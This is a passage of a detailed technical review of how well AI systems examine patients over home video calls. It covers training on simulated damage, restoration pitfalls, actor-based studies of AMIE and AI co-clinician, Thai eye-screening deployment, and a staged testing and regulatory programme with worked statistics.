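He and colleagues tested whether training on simulated damage helps a model with real footage. They trained the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on 30,924 questions about artificially damaged videos, and its accuracy on real footage rose from 76.7% to 81.1%. This almost matched a model with three times as many parameters that had not had this training. Accuracy rose by 5.5 percentage points in rain, 4.5 at night, 4.1 in snow and 2.8 in fog.

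Part of that gain may come from practice with this type of question, especially since most of the improvement on the easier questions came within the first 3,000 training questions. Training a second copy of the model on the same questions with undamaged videos would separate the effect of practice from the effect of training on damaged video.

Too much training on simulated damage made the model worse on real footage. With large parameter changes at each step, extending the training from half a pass through the data to two passes raised accuracy on simulated damage from 85.7% to 87.4%, but lowered accuracy on real footage from 77.8% to 75.0%, below the untrained model's score. A developer who compared the two versions only on simulated damage would have chosen the one that was less accurate on real footage.

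He and colleagues also trained a student model, given only the damaged video, to match the word-by-word predictions of a teacher model given the clean video and the correct answer. This raised the starting model's accuracy on real footage from 78.1% to 80.4% and took about twice as much computing as ordinary training. In medicine, the method could make contextual completion worse, because the teacher may confidently predict a sign that isn't visible in the damaged video.

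#### How much of the model to change

Retraining every parameter takes a lot of computation, so developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. In RobustMedCLIP, LoRA trained only about 1% of the parameters, and Imam and colleagues recommend it for robustness. Cui and colleagues, however, found LoRA less robust than full retraining in models that outline organs or lesions. When images were degraded, the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one (measured from 0 to 1) fell by 0.048 after LoRA and by 0.025 after full retraining.

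Imam and colleagues compared a LoRA-trained model with models that had no such training, while Cui and colleagues compared LoRA with other ways of training. LoRA can be better than no such training and still worse than full retraining, though its ranking against full retraining depends on the model. On close-up images of skin lesions, the outlining model SAM-Med2D lost 0.106 under general damage after LoRA training, compared with 0.029 after full retraining. Another outlining model, MedSAM, lost slightly less after LoRA training than after full retraining.

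Training on more clean images doesn't reliably improve a model's accuracy on damaged ones. When Imam and colleagues trained RobustMedCLIP on 10% of the blood-cell training images instead of 7%, its accuracy rose from 73% to 80% on clean images but fell from 45% to 43% on damaged ones.

### Does simulated damage predict real performance?

Simulating faults allows a fair comparison because the same video can be tested with and without the fault. Critics argue that real faults look different from simulated ones. *Robust Test-time Video-Text Retrieval* (2026) points out that tests usually damage each frame separately and neglect how frames relate to one another. *INFACT* (2026), for example, applies motion blur to the whole picture in every frame, whereas on a real call, a long exposure blurs a patient's moving arm but leaves the wall behind it sharp. He et al. simulated low bitrate more realistically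 by using a real video encoder, but they gave each video only one kind of damage, and a home call can combine a dim room with a weak connection.

Their results give the critics some support. Gemma 4 beat Cosmos-Reason2, a model of similar size, by 3.4 to 7.0 points in simulated rain, snow, night and fog, but trailed it by 5.2 to 7.4 points in real footage of the same four conditions. The real footage also had different scenes and questions, so the results don't prove that the simulated weather caused the reversal.

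The models ranked in broadly the same order on both sets. The weakest of the 23 was the same on both, and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 was near the top on both. Simulation therefore seems good enough to rule out weak models and to find which faults most harm a particular model's performance. It is a poor basis for choosing between two models that perform similarly, and neither simulation nor driving footage can establish an error rate for patients' homes.

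### Training on recordings from real homes

Real home recordings contain the faults that a model will encounter in use, in realistic combinations. *Beyond Blur* notes that the photographs in SCIN, a Google collection of skin pictures that people took themselves, vary widely in resolution, lighting, distance, angle and background. But such data is scarce. *Enhanced Dermatology Image Quality Assessment via Cross-Domain Training* (2025) says that an earlier collection of 934 skin images with real faults may have been too small for models to learn what the faults look like.

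Correct labels are harder to get for degraded video because a doctor watching it may miss the same sign as the model. The label has to come from another source, such as an in-person examination on the same day. A developer could also film a movement with the patient's own phone and a good camera at the same time. A clinician would label the sharp video, then check whether the sign is still visible in the phone's version.

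Real recordings also contain misleading clues. If most of the patients with tremor used tablets from one clinic, the model could learn to recognise the tablet rather than the tremor. Repeated pictures of the same patient can inflate the results too. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* found several dermatoscope images that clearly showed the same lesion. If one of these images is in the training data and another is in the test data, the model can score well by remembering the lesion, so all recordings of one patient must stay in the same set.

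### Adapting during the call

Test-time adaptation adjusts the model to the incoming pictures without using the correct answers. One method rescales the model's internal values so that their average and spread match those from training. In the dim-room example, this would double the red values and restore the contrast the model was trained on.

Correcting colours for the lighting can also remove a sign of disease. If a jaundiced face fills the frame, the software may treat the yellow as part of the lighting and correct it, as automatic white balance does. Another method adjusts the model to make its answers more confident, which makes it more certain of a mistake when its first answer is wrong. The software also has to undo these adjustments after each call, or one patient's yellow lamp will affect the next patient's result.

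A developer who rents a model from another company may not be able to change its parameters, but some methods leave them unchanged. *Perceive and Calibrate* (2025) proposes one that needs no retraining and reports large improvements, but the image damage was simulated noise typical of MRI, CT and X-ray. *Robust Test-time Video-Text Retrieval* provides a benchmark for comparing adaptation methods on video, where the task is to match videos with text. Both settings differ greatly from a home examination.

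### Combining frames

Averaging several frames reduces random noise without retraining the model. The software first has to line up the frames, because the patient moves between them. The noise that remains, as a share of the noise in one frame, is

√(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

where n is the number of frames and ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two of them. When the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the noise shrinks by the usual factor of √n. Compressed frames share errors, because they copy parts of one another. If ρ is 0.5, 25 frames cut the noise only to 72% instead of a fifth, and extra frames bring very little further improvement.

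Combining frames suits a rash on a still forearm but not the "empty can" shoulder test, because it can hide movement. If the patient's arm sinks in one frame out of five, averaging leaves a faint ghost of the lowered arm, and taking each pixel's median value across the frames removes it completely. Even for a rash, choosing the sharpest frame may work better than averaging when the software can't align the frames accurately.

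### Restoring the picture

Restoration software brightens the picture, sharpens it or removes noise from it before the model receives it. *Mobile Imaging Solutions for Medical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that many systems for inflammatory skin disease process pictures heavily in this way. This can help by making the picture more like those the model learned from. Doubling the brightness of the dim rash moves its red values back into the range the simple model can use, although it adds no information.

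Restoration can't recover a sign that the recording doesn't contain. Suppose heavy compression makes 100 patches of skin look identical, although 30 of them had scaling with a strength of 6 and 70 were smooth. The software receives the same pixels each time, so nothing in them can tell it which patches had scaling. What it draws depends on its design:

- Software trained to minimise the average squared error draws scaling with a strength of 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 on all 100 patches. This weakens the sign in 30 patients and invents a faint one in 70.
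- Software that draws a realistic example at random, in the right proportion, puts full scaling on 30 patches. On average, only 9 of these really had it. The other 21 were smooth, and the software has erased the scaling from 21 patches that did have it.

The second result would look more convincing and score higher for sharpness or realism, although it is wrong for 42 of the 100 patches. Digitally removing hair from an image has the same problem. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* notes that hair often hides the border of a lesion, so software that removes the hair has to guess where the border runs.

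A useful test of restoration therefore measures the clinical finding in the same recordings with and without restoration. The pulse research is a good model because researchers can use an independent reference to check whether a brighter or cleaner picture gives a more accurate reading. For skin, the test needs patients with and without the sign, so that it counts both the real signs the software removes and the false ones it adds.

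Bezerra and colleagues' skin-photography app avoids the problem by asking for a new picture instead of correcting a bad one. When the patient can't provide a better picture, the developer can give the model both the original and the restored version. A sign that appears only in the restored version should not be recorded as observed.

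## Controlled studies compared with telehealth at home

Most tests of training and restoration use single pictures or short clips. The main evidence on whole consultations comes from the two Google studies with patient actors. Both compared an AI with primary care physicians, but they got opposite results on physical examination.

| | AI co-clinician study | AMIE (Video) study |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 120 | 300 |
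| Scenarios | 20 | 100 |
| People playing patients | 10 hospital doctors in training | 15 professional actors |
| Physicians for comparison | 3 | 10 |
| Who scored the examination | The person playing the patient | One of 20 other physicians, from a recording |
| AI's examination score | 51% | 74% |
| Physicians' examination score | 73% | 47% |

### Hospital doctors as patients

In the AI co-clinician study, a doctor in training acted out each scenario four times, in random order: once each with AI co-clinician, the same system without its Planner, GPT-Realtime and a physician. A second doctor repeated ten of the scenarios, so each of the four had 30 encounters. The ten people on camera were 31 years old on average, and eight were men. They used laptops in quiet rooms and had technical support.

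The examination scores are uncertain because each is based on only 30 encounters. The 95% confidence intervals are about 41% to 62% for AI co-clinician and 65% to 81% for the physicians. These don't overlap, so the physicians' lead is fairly secure. When two people played the same scenario, they also ranked the physicians and AI systems similarly on examination.

Picture quality probably explains little of this gap. Shah and colleagues found that the system left out examinations it could have done and gave instructions that were too vague to follow. It also scored 39% on asking about past illnesses, which doesn't require a camera, compared with 93% for the physicians. A bad picture at home would add to these weaknesses.

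The people playing the patients gave the scores immediately after each encounter. They knew which sign they had shown, even if an outside rater might miss it. But they also knew when they were talking to a physician, and they couldn't tell how clear their picture was at the other end.

The paper gives two counts of the encounters that the team had to repeat for technical reasons. The count is four out of 120 in the results section, but "5 of the 80 AI encounters" in a later section, which attributes the failures to agents that timed out or stopped. The second count also doesn't fit the study design, because three AI systems with 30 encounters each make 90, not 80. Depending on which figures are right, between 3% and 6% of encounters failed, even with good equipment and technical support at hand. The team could start again, but a patient at home might give up.

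### Professional actors and 100 scenarios

Nagda and colleagues tested AMIE (Video) with professional actors aged 20 to 75. Each scenario involved three consultations, one with AMIE (Video), one with the text-only AMIE and one with a physician on video. The same evaluator scored all three. Nobody told the evaluators which was which, but AMIE's synthetic voice sounded different from a physician's.

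The scenarios covered the heart and lungs, the abdomen, the head and throat, the nervous system and mental health, and the muscles and joints. In two cases from each of these five areas, the complaint had already cleared up, so the right answer was that nothing was wrong. This improves on the AI co-clinician study, which had no such cases and so couldn't show whether the system would diagnose disease in a healthy person.

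The team left out skin conditions because actors can't produce a convincing rash. It also left out children, pregnancy and examinations of intimate areas. Each scenario had to be something an actor could perform, such as wincing or limping, which ruled out signs such as skin turning yellow or blue. The study therefore favoured movements and behaviour, which tend to stay visible in poor light, over colour changes, which are the signs most likely to be missed in it.

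The actors and physicians had practised on 20 other scenarios before the main study. The physicians did so partly to prevent technical problems.

### What the examination scores measure

The text-only AMIE provides a useful check on the scores, because it could neither see nor hear the patient.

| Score | AMIE (Video) | AMIE (Text) | Physicians on video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-specific points for perception and examination | 74% | 41% | 47% |
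| Use of live video | 77% | 30% | 51% |
| Partnering with the patient in an examination | 72% | 51% | 39% |

The physicians could see the patient, but they scored only six points higher than a text chat on the case-specific checklist and lower than it on partnering with the patient. This makes sense because the evaluators checked whether the doctor asked the patient to perform a movement or take a measurement and then confirmed the result in words, all of which a system can do in writing.

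The checklist for a woman with gastritis (an inflamed stomach lining) has the same limitation. It gives one point for checking for "systemic signs (fatigue, pallor)" and another for noting that she isn't in severe distress. The actor isn't pale, so the first point can't show whether the system would recognise pallor. A system whose video had frozen could earn the second point by luck.

AMIE (Video)'s 27-point lead over the physicians therefore largely reflects that it did more examining. Nagda and colleagues report that the physicians often relied on questions instead of asking patients to move, perhaps because they were used to examining people in person. They also caution that nobody knows how many of the extra examinations were clinically necessary. The 33-point difference between AMIE (Video) and its text-only version is a better guide to what picture and sound add, though patients also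 follow spoken instructions more easily than typed ones.

The physicians were also at a disadvantage because they kept their cameras off, so that their appearance would not influence the actors. In the AI co-clinician study, patients couldn't see the physician either. Yet in that study's sample dialogue for the construction worker, the doctor holds out an arm to demonstrate the "empty can" test. A physician who has to describe the movement in words loses one of the main advantages of a video call. With cameras on, as in ordinary practice, the physicians' examination scores might have been higher in both studies.

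The rise from 51% to 74% between the two Google systems does not show that the technology improved, because the studies used different scenarios, checklists, actors and raters. The physicians' score fell from 73% to 47% between the same studies.

### Neither study made the picture worse

Neither paper, in its main text or appendices, reports a test that changed the lighting, camera, connection or mirroring while the patient showed the same sign. The appendix on AI co-clinician contains the scoring criteria, detailed scores, examples of the Planner at work and information about the people on camera. The appendix on AMIE (Video) covers its taxonomy, automated tests, pilot study, questionnaires and interviews. The automated tests include a category for lighting and framing, but they don't compare the same sign in good and bad conditions.

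The two studies therefore neither confirm nor refute the claim that low light and mirrored views are a "foundational hurdle". Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their actors couldn't represent the variety of homes, cameras and patients' behaviour. Nagda and colleagues say that AMIE (Video) is not ready for clinical use, and that poor sound or picture quality may make subtle signs hard to detect. Both statements are reasonable, but neither is quantified.

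A rough calculation shows how bad home calls would have to be to cancel AMIE (Video)'s lead. Suppose that on a share q of calls, the picture is so poor that the system earns nothing for perception and examination, while the physicians keep their 47% on every call. The two are level when

74 × (1 − q) = 47

which gives a q of about 0.36. More than a third of all calls would have to fail completely before the physicians caught up, even if bad pictures did not affect the physicians at all. For AI co-clinician, the calculation is pointless, because the system was already behind with a good picture.

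That is a serious argument against treating poor pictures as decisive, but it concerns average performance. A missed sign and an invented sign both score zero on a checklist, although the invented one can do far more harm. If the system reports a strong arm from a frozen picture, the construction worker may go back to lifting plywood. The word "hurdle" therefore seems justified for safety, where a few confident errors matter, but it remains unproven for average performance.

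### What changes on a call from home

#### Older patients

The people who most need a consultation at home often differ from those in these studies. The median age group of the AMIE (Video) actors was 30 to 40. Nagda and colleagues say an essential next step is testing with older people who have several illnesses, or impaired senses or memory.

*Assessing Telemedicine Unreadiness Among Older Adults in the United States During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Lam, Lu and colleagues, 2020) used a 2018 survey of people aged 65 and over to estimate how many were unready for a video visit. It counted people as unready if they had serious trouble with hearing, speech or sight, had possible dementia, or lacked a suitable device or recent experience of going online. By this definition, 38% of the whole group and 72% of those over 85 were unready. The 38% is probably too high for 2026 because more older people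 now use smartphones, though a smartphone doesn't help those who can't hear or remember the instructions.

#### Carers behind the camera

Lam and colleagues also estimated how many people would still be unready if someone helped them set up the call. The share fell only from 38% to 32%, because help with a device does not solve the other problems.

During the examination, a carer who holds the phone can follow the patient across the room, keep the feet in the picture and use the rear camera, which is usually better than the front one. The construction worker's partner could press down on his arm to supply the resistance that the "empty can" test needs. But an untrained partner presses with unknown force, so weakness would be harder to judge than in a clinic.

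A carer can also cause new errors. A hand-held phone shakes, and the carer's voice is closer to the microphone than the patient's breathing. If the carer's arm enters the picture, the system has to distinguish it from the patient's. If the rear camera faces the patient, the patient can't see the screen and may not notice that part of the body is out of view. Neither Google study describes a second person taking part in a call, so it is unknown how the two systems would perform with a carer present.

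#### Camera position

To judge how someone walks, the system has to see the whole body. Suppose a laptop camera covers a vertical angle of 40 degrees and stands at half the patient's height. A patient 1.8 metres tall then has to stand back by

0.9 / tan 20° = 2.5 metres

Many bedrooms don't have that much free space in front of a desk. A picture 720 pixels high also has only four pixels for each centimetre of the patient, which is enough to show a limp but not a trembling finger.

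Distance also weakens sound. In the open, moving from 0.5 to 2.5 metres away from the microphone reduces the sound that reaches it directly by 14 decibels, to a twenty-fifth of its power. A patient who steps back to show how they walk may therefore become too quiet for the system to detect their breathing. The system has to examine walking and breathing at different distances, and each change takes time and another instruction. Shah and colleagues chose doctors to play the patients partly because the role required medical knowledge, and they acknowledge that doctors would follow such instructions with unusual precision.

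#### Failed connections and silences

One of the AMIE (Video) actors said in an interview that silences raised worries that the connection had failed, "especially with the AI". On a home call, the connection sometimes will have failed. A patient who can't tell a slow reply from a lost connection may hang up too early, or keep holding up a painful arm after the system has stopped receiving video. Some actors suggested an on-screen indicator that the system was still working on its reply. To be useful at home, the indicator would also have to show when the system had stopped receiving video.

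Patients may also say less to an AI. Nagda and colleagues cite Reis and colleagues (2026), who found that people described their symptoms less well when they believed they were talking to a chatbot rather than a physician. An actor's script largely removes this problem because it specifies what the patient will reveal when asked. At home, a system that has to rely on questions because the picture is bad may get worse answers than the studies suggest.

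Neither paper estimates how often each of these faults occurs. Without those rates, nobody can convert a score from a quiet room into an expected score for a population of patients. The survey of older people doesn't provide them, because it measures who can take part in a call, not what the picture looks like during the call.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

An earlier Google system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness, shows what can happen when an accurate model is used in ordinary rooms. In previous tests, the system had detected over 90% of the cases that needed a specialist and correctly cleared over 90% of the others. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of its use in 11 Thai clinics, where nurses photographed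 patients' eyes and uploaded the pictures for an immediate result.

Over the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs (21%) as too poor to judge. Lighting was one of the main reasons. A good photograph of the retina requires a wide pupil, and pupils widen in the dark, but only two of the 11 clinics had a screening room that staff could darken.

If a patient needs one usable photograph of each eye and the rejections are independent, the chance of at least one rejection is

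1 − 0.79² = 38%

A bright room spoils both photographs at once, so the share of patients affected is between 21% and 38%. The same reasoning applies to a home examination that needs several usable views.

The connection also caused delays. At some clinics, each picture took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. At one clinic, the internet failed for two hours, and staff screened about 100 patients that day instead of 200.

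The developers designed the system to reject bad photographs instead of guessing, which was the safe choice, but they did not make the next step manageable for patients. Under the original rules, a rejected photograph meant a referral to a specialist elsewhere. Some patients faced a long journey and lost a day's work, although their eyes might have been healthy. Nurses became frustrated when the system rejected photographs that they considered good enough.

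The team then changed the rules so that an eye specialist reviewed rejected photographs and the patient's records before anyone had to travel. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) reported results from a larger group of 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The system detected 91% of the cases that threatened sight, compared with 85% for the retina specialists who checked its work. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients. The study began in December 2018 and overlapped with the earlier fieldwork, so it is not a clean before-and-after comparison. It does show that a system can have problems with light and connections and still work well in clinics in the same country.

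The Thai clinics are only partly comparable to home calls. They had a special camera and trained nurses, and the model had one narrow task. Homes have neither the camera nor the nurses, so more than 21% of views could be unusable. The errors would probably differ too, because the eye-screening system rejected poor photographs, while some multimodal models diagnose disease from a black picture. Few rejections on home calls would therefore not show that the pictures were good.

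### Real patients, but in text

Google has tested AMIE with real patients, but by written chat. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) report the test in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, published in *The Lancet* in October. Patients of a Boston clinic who had booked an urgent appointment first chatted with AMIE from home. According to Libnanews' *AMIE*, 114 people took part between April and November 2025, and 98 completed both the chat and the appointment.

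The clinic had already screened out emergencies. The study also excluded psychiatric complaints and known pregnancies, and accepted only English-speaking adults who were existing patients and could use the clinic's digital system. Although the study included patients at home, these criteria left out many of the people who have the most difficulty with technology.

A doctor followed every chat as it happened and could stop it. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that the doctors never had to, though they noted one hallucination (an invented statement) and added clarifications in five cases. No stops in 98 chats is encouraging but can't rule out a low rate. If each chat had a 3% chance of needing a stop, a run of 98 without one would still occur with a probability of

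0.97⁹⁸ = 5%

so the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%. The absence of stops also depended on a doctor who was reading along and could correct errors before they became dangerous. Written chat is easier to supervise than video, because a doctor can read every word that reaches the AI. On a video call, the supervisor would also have to see the same frames as the model.

The most informative result is the drop in diagnostic accuracy.

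| AMIE in text chat | With actors (2026) | With clinic patients (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 90% | 56% |
| Correct diagnosis among the top three | 97% | 75% |

Part of this drop has ordinary explanations. The clinic used an earlier version of AMIE. Scenario writers decide the correct diagnosis in advance, while in a clinic the final diagnosis may be uncertain or need tests that AMIE did not have. Libnanews also notes that AMIE lacked the full medical record. AMIE did not use a camera in either setting, so lighting and mirroring cannot explain any of the difference. A live video system would probably face a similar drop when it moved from actors to patients, and a poor picture could reduce its accuracy further.

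Shah and colleagues cite the clinic study as evidence that actors rate a chatbot's empathy considerably higher than real patients do, because actors are not discussing their own health.

The clinic's doctors found the chats useful, but they completed questionnaires for only 60 of the 98 appointments. They had read AMIE's report before 44 appointments and said it had helped them prepare for 33 of those. The questionnaires measured doctors' opinions of the report, not whether patients got better care.

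*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) was a much larger online trial, which Google offered to 5,960 adults in the United States through its health app. It compared a basic chatbot with two versions of an agent that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive than the chatbot's and about equally safe. Participants who used an agent were also more likely to report feeling prepared immediately after the chat. The trial did not test whether an AI can recognise a clinical sign, so it has little bearing on video examinations.

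The earlier studies with real patients that Nagda and colleagues cite also concern text-based AI. Neither Google paper reports or cites a test of live video AI with patients at home, though someone may already be running one. The evidence on video comes from testing with actors.

### Physicians on the same bad call

Doctors also have trouble seeing a patient in a dim room or on frozen video. Comparing an AI on a bad home call with a physician on a good one would be unfair and might lead a hospital to reject a useful system. A fair comparison would test both on the same degraded call and measure how much worse each one performs.

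The pilot for the AMIE (Video) study comes closest to testing the effect of a degraded picture, although it removed the picture altogether. The same actor played each of 20 scenarios six times, with AMIE and with a physician, each by text, sound alone, and video with sound. The table shows the scores for perception and examination.

| | Text | Sound only | Sound and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE | 42.5% | 52.1% | 70.4% |
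| Physicians | 26.2% | 37.9% | 55.0% |

Without the picture, AMIE lost 18.3 points and the physicians lost 17.1. The difference between the losses is

18.3 − 17.1 = 1.2 points

which suggests that AMIE depended on the picture about as much as the physicians did. But the confidence intervals are wide. If the four scores are treated as independent, the uncertainty in that 1.2 is more than 25 points in either direction. The pilot also used a different physician for each of the three formats, so some of the physicians' loss may reflect who was on the call.

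The scoring is another weakness. An AI model graded the pilot from the transcripts and the questionnaires that AMIE and the physicians completed afterwards. It wasn't given the video, so it couldn't check whether a reported sign was really there, and an invented sign could have earned the same points as a real one.

A missing picture is also a simpler problem than a bad one. On a sound-only call, everyone knows that nobody can see the patient, and a sensible clinician asks more questions. A mirrored or discoloured picture still looks like evidence. The physicians' preference for questions lowered their scores in the main study, but it might protect them here, because a doctor who relies less on the picture is less likely to be misled when it is wrong. In the pilot, the overall score fell by 2.2 points for the physicians and by 6.0 for AMIE when the video was missing, though this difference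 is also well within the uncertainty.

A degraded call would probably also harm the performance of physicians and AMIE (Video) unequally. A physician can interrupt a movement that is out of view, which AMIE (Video) can't do. But the AI can keep asking for a better view without tiring, and the actors described it as unhurried. The published scores can't show which difference matters more.

The right comparison also depends on what care the patient would otherwise get. If the alternative is a physician on video, it would be acceptable for video to impair the AI as much as it impairs the physician. If the alternative is an appointment in person, the AI has to be compared with a clinician who can turn on a light and press on the patient's shoulder. For a patient who would otherwise see nobody, even a limited examination could be worth having, provided the system reports what it could not see.

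Google proposes a fourth arrangement, which The Decoder describes as "triadic care". The AI helps the patient while a doctor keeps clinical authority. The doctor can catch faulty reasoning but is less likely to catch an error caused by a faulty picture. If the construction worker's video is mirrored, the doctor, like the AI, sees the tear in the left shoulder.

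## Tests, monitoring and regulation before deployment

A supervising doctor who sees the same faulty picture may repeat the AI's error, so the developer has to find such errors before patients depend on the system. Because no single test can find them all, the table sets out a six-stage programme.

| Stage | What happens | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The developer lists the signs, patients, devices and conditions that the system will support. | What to test and what counts as a failure |
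| Replay | The system receives recorded consultations, both clean and with controlled degradation. | How much each fault changes the findings |
| Live home sessions | Patients call from their own homes while a clinician stands by. | Whether the system can get a better view |
| Silent running | The system watches real consultations with clinicians, and nobody acts on its output. | How often each fault occurs in ordinary use |
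| Supervised release | The system consults with a limited group of patients, and clinicians check its findings. | Whether the safeguards hold when care depends on them |
| Monitoring | The developer tracks errors, rejected views and changes in phones and models. | Whether performance is slipping |

### Defining what the system supports

The claim that a system "works on home video calls" is too vague to test. A testable claim for the construction worker's examination might be that the system can judge how high an adult lifts each arm, on a listed set of phones, with the whole arm in view. The claim must also state what the system does outside those limits, such as asking twice for a better view and then arranging an appointment.

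It is more practical to set limits on image properties the software can measure during every call, such as the noise on the skin or the number of pixels across the arm, than to set a minimum light level in lux. Patients can't easily measure lux, and the same light gives different pictures on different cameras. Laboratory tests can then show which light levels usually meet the limits.

The developer should also set the pass marks before seeing any results. Regulators have so far given little guidance on how to do this. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) released a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026. Lenz (2026) objects in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA paper discusses how to test a device without explaining how developers should set the requirements behind their pass marks.

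### Scoring the same encounter twice

A paired test gives the system the same encounter twice, once clean and once degraded. Suppose a developer replays 300 recordings of different patients at a high bitrate and then at a low one, and asks the system about the same visible sign each time.

| | Right at low bitrate | Wrong at low bitrate |
|---|---|---|
| Right at high bitrate | 240 | 30 |
| Wrong at high bitrate | 6 | 24 |

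Accuracy falls from 270 out of 300 (90%) to 246 out of 300 (82%). Only the recordings whose result changed affect the difference:

(30 − 6) / 300 = 8 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 12 points. With different patients in each condition, the developer would need about 1,250 patients to get the same precision, because some patients' signs are harder to see than others'.

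Pairing tests in good and poor conditions also separates errors caused by the video from errors caused by the system. In good conditions, AI co-clinician earned 67% of the points for detecting red flags (warning signs of a dangerous condition), while the physicians earned 87%. Shah and colleagues found that it did not properly screen for self-harm in the depression case, although such screening doesn't require a camera. If researchers had tested it only in dim rooms, they might have attributed these errors to the lighting.

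Models can also give different answers to identical input, so the developer should replay the clean version twice. If 5% of the answers change between the two runs, a similar percentage of changes at low bitrate may be due to chance.

The software has to add the faults in the order they occur on a call, with speckle before compression, because speckle affects how the encoder allocates data. A real encoder and a network emulator, which deliberately delays and drops packets, can reproduce a weak connection well. The developer can compare cameras by filming one movement with several phones mounted side by side. Light is harder to reproduce, because darkening a finished video leaves out what the phone's own software does in a dim room. The patient has to repeat the movement under different lamps, so the paired videos no longer match exactly.

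### What to count

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Missed red flags | Of the encounters with a red flag, the share in which the system did not detect it or act on it |
| Wrong side | Of the findings that name a side, the share that name the wrong one |
| Unsupported findings | Of the examination findings stated, the share with no evidence in the material the model received |
| Correct abstention | Of the unusable views, the share that the system declined to judge, reported alongside the share of usable views it declined |
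| Successful recapture | Of the requests for a better view, the share that produced a usable one |
| Worst-group result | The poorest result on each measure for any skin tone, age group, phone type or other group chosen in advance |

The choice of denominator can make the same result look better or worse. A system that names the wrong side in 3 of 300 consultations has an error rate of 1% across all consultations, but if it named a side in only 60 of them, its error rate for sides is 5%.

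Averaging these measures into one score would let better conversation make up for a missed emergency. Shah and colleagues' scoring rules are a partial precedent for avoiding this. They separate "non-negotiable" steps, such as recommending urgent care when a patient needs it, from matters of style. In one back pain case, the system had to ask about fever, chills and injected drugs. Testers therefore have to count unasked questions like these as missed red flags too.

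### Why replay can't test a request for more light

A recording can't respond to the system. If the system asks the construction worker to turn on a lamp, the recorded room stays dark and he answers whatever the original clinician asked, so the conversation no longer makes sense from that point.

A tester can stop the recording at a dark moment and check whether the system's next sentence requests more light. Nagda and colleagues used this approach in their automated tests of single replies. But the tester chooses the moment, whereas on a live call the system has to detect the problem during an examination. The test also can't show whether the patient would understand the request, own a suitable lamp or aim it correctly.

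Nagda and colleagues' simulated conversations do respond to the system, but they can't fill this gap. They convey visible signs, such as the patient pressing on the lower right abdomen and wincing, in captions that are equally readable whether the room is bright or dark.

### From real homes to supervised release

Live sessions at home are therefore the earliest stage that can measure successful recapture. Each patient could perform the examination once in the room as it is and once with the light and camera position improved by a helper. The order should be random, because a sore shoulder may hurt more the second time. A clinician who examines the patient in person on the same day supplies the correct answer. To test whether the system's instructions help, researchers could have half of the patients hear a specific request, such as "please close the curtain behind you", and the other half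 only "please show me again". The TrueImage 2.0 pilot had no such comparison.

In silent running, also called shadow deployment, the system runs in a live clinical setting without affecting care. This can supply the fault rates that neither Google study reported. Silent running has the same weakness as replay, because the clinician decides when to ask for more light. But a tester can find moments when the clinician said something like "I can't see your elbow" and check whether the system's quality check had flagged the view by then. The clinician's findings are an imperfect reference, because the clinician and the system may both miss a sign in the same picture. Silent running puts patients at little risk, so a developer could start it before the home sessions and use the fault rates to plan them.

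During supervised release, the developer limits which signs the system assesses, which patients it is used with and how many calls it handles. The system might start with arm movement and leave out skin colour, with a doctor confirming each finding before the patient receives advice. The log has to keep the AI's original finding as well as the doctor's correction. Otherwise, the developer would be measuring the AI and the doctor together and would learn little about what would happen with less supervision.

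Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary of the discussion paper, describes a similar mixture of methods. FDA is considering benchmarks followed by "clinical confirmation", which could mean tests on past patient data, shadow deployment, review by clinicians or a prospective study. Lenz adds sessions with standardised patients. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), FDA does not suggest that every such device needs a prospective trial. That is reasonable for software that summarises records, but live sessions are hard to replace for a system that guides an examination at home, because past data and shadow deployment can't show whether it can obtain a usable view.

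### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. It gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is 5%. For 300 trials,

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

so 300 trials without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 1%. A handy approximation is 3/n. A single failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the developer would then need about 475 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%.

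Now suppose the developer tests four lighting levels, three cameras, three connections and two orientations (normal and mirrored). These make

4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations

and 300 trials of each make 21,600. At nine minutes per consultation, that is 3,240 hours of calls. Replay makes this manageable, since computers can run many tests at once and recordings of the same 300 patients can serve every combination. Live sessions on that scale are unrealistic.

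Even 21,600 trials would not give a clear result. A very good system, with a failure rate of 0.1% in every combination, would still fail at least once in about 19 of the 72 combinations. A developer who required zero failures would almost certainly reject it.

The number of trials can also overstate the evidence. If 30 patients each take part ten times, their results are not independent. With n trials, m trials per patient and a correlation of ρ between one patient's results, the equivalent number of independent trials is

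n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the 300 trials give only as much information as about 55 independent ones, and the upper bound on the error rate rises from 1% to more than 5%. The bound is also high for small groups. If 30 of 300 patients have the darkest skin and none of them has a wrong result, the upper bound for that group is 9.5%.

Testing whether the system misses red flags requires patients who have them. If 5% of callers have one, finding 300 such patients would take about 6,000 ordinary consultations. The developer therefore has to recruit patients known to have red flags, as well as patients without them so that the test also measures false alarms.

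#### Testing combinations together

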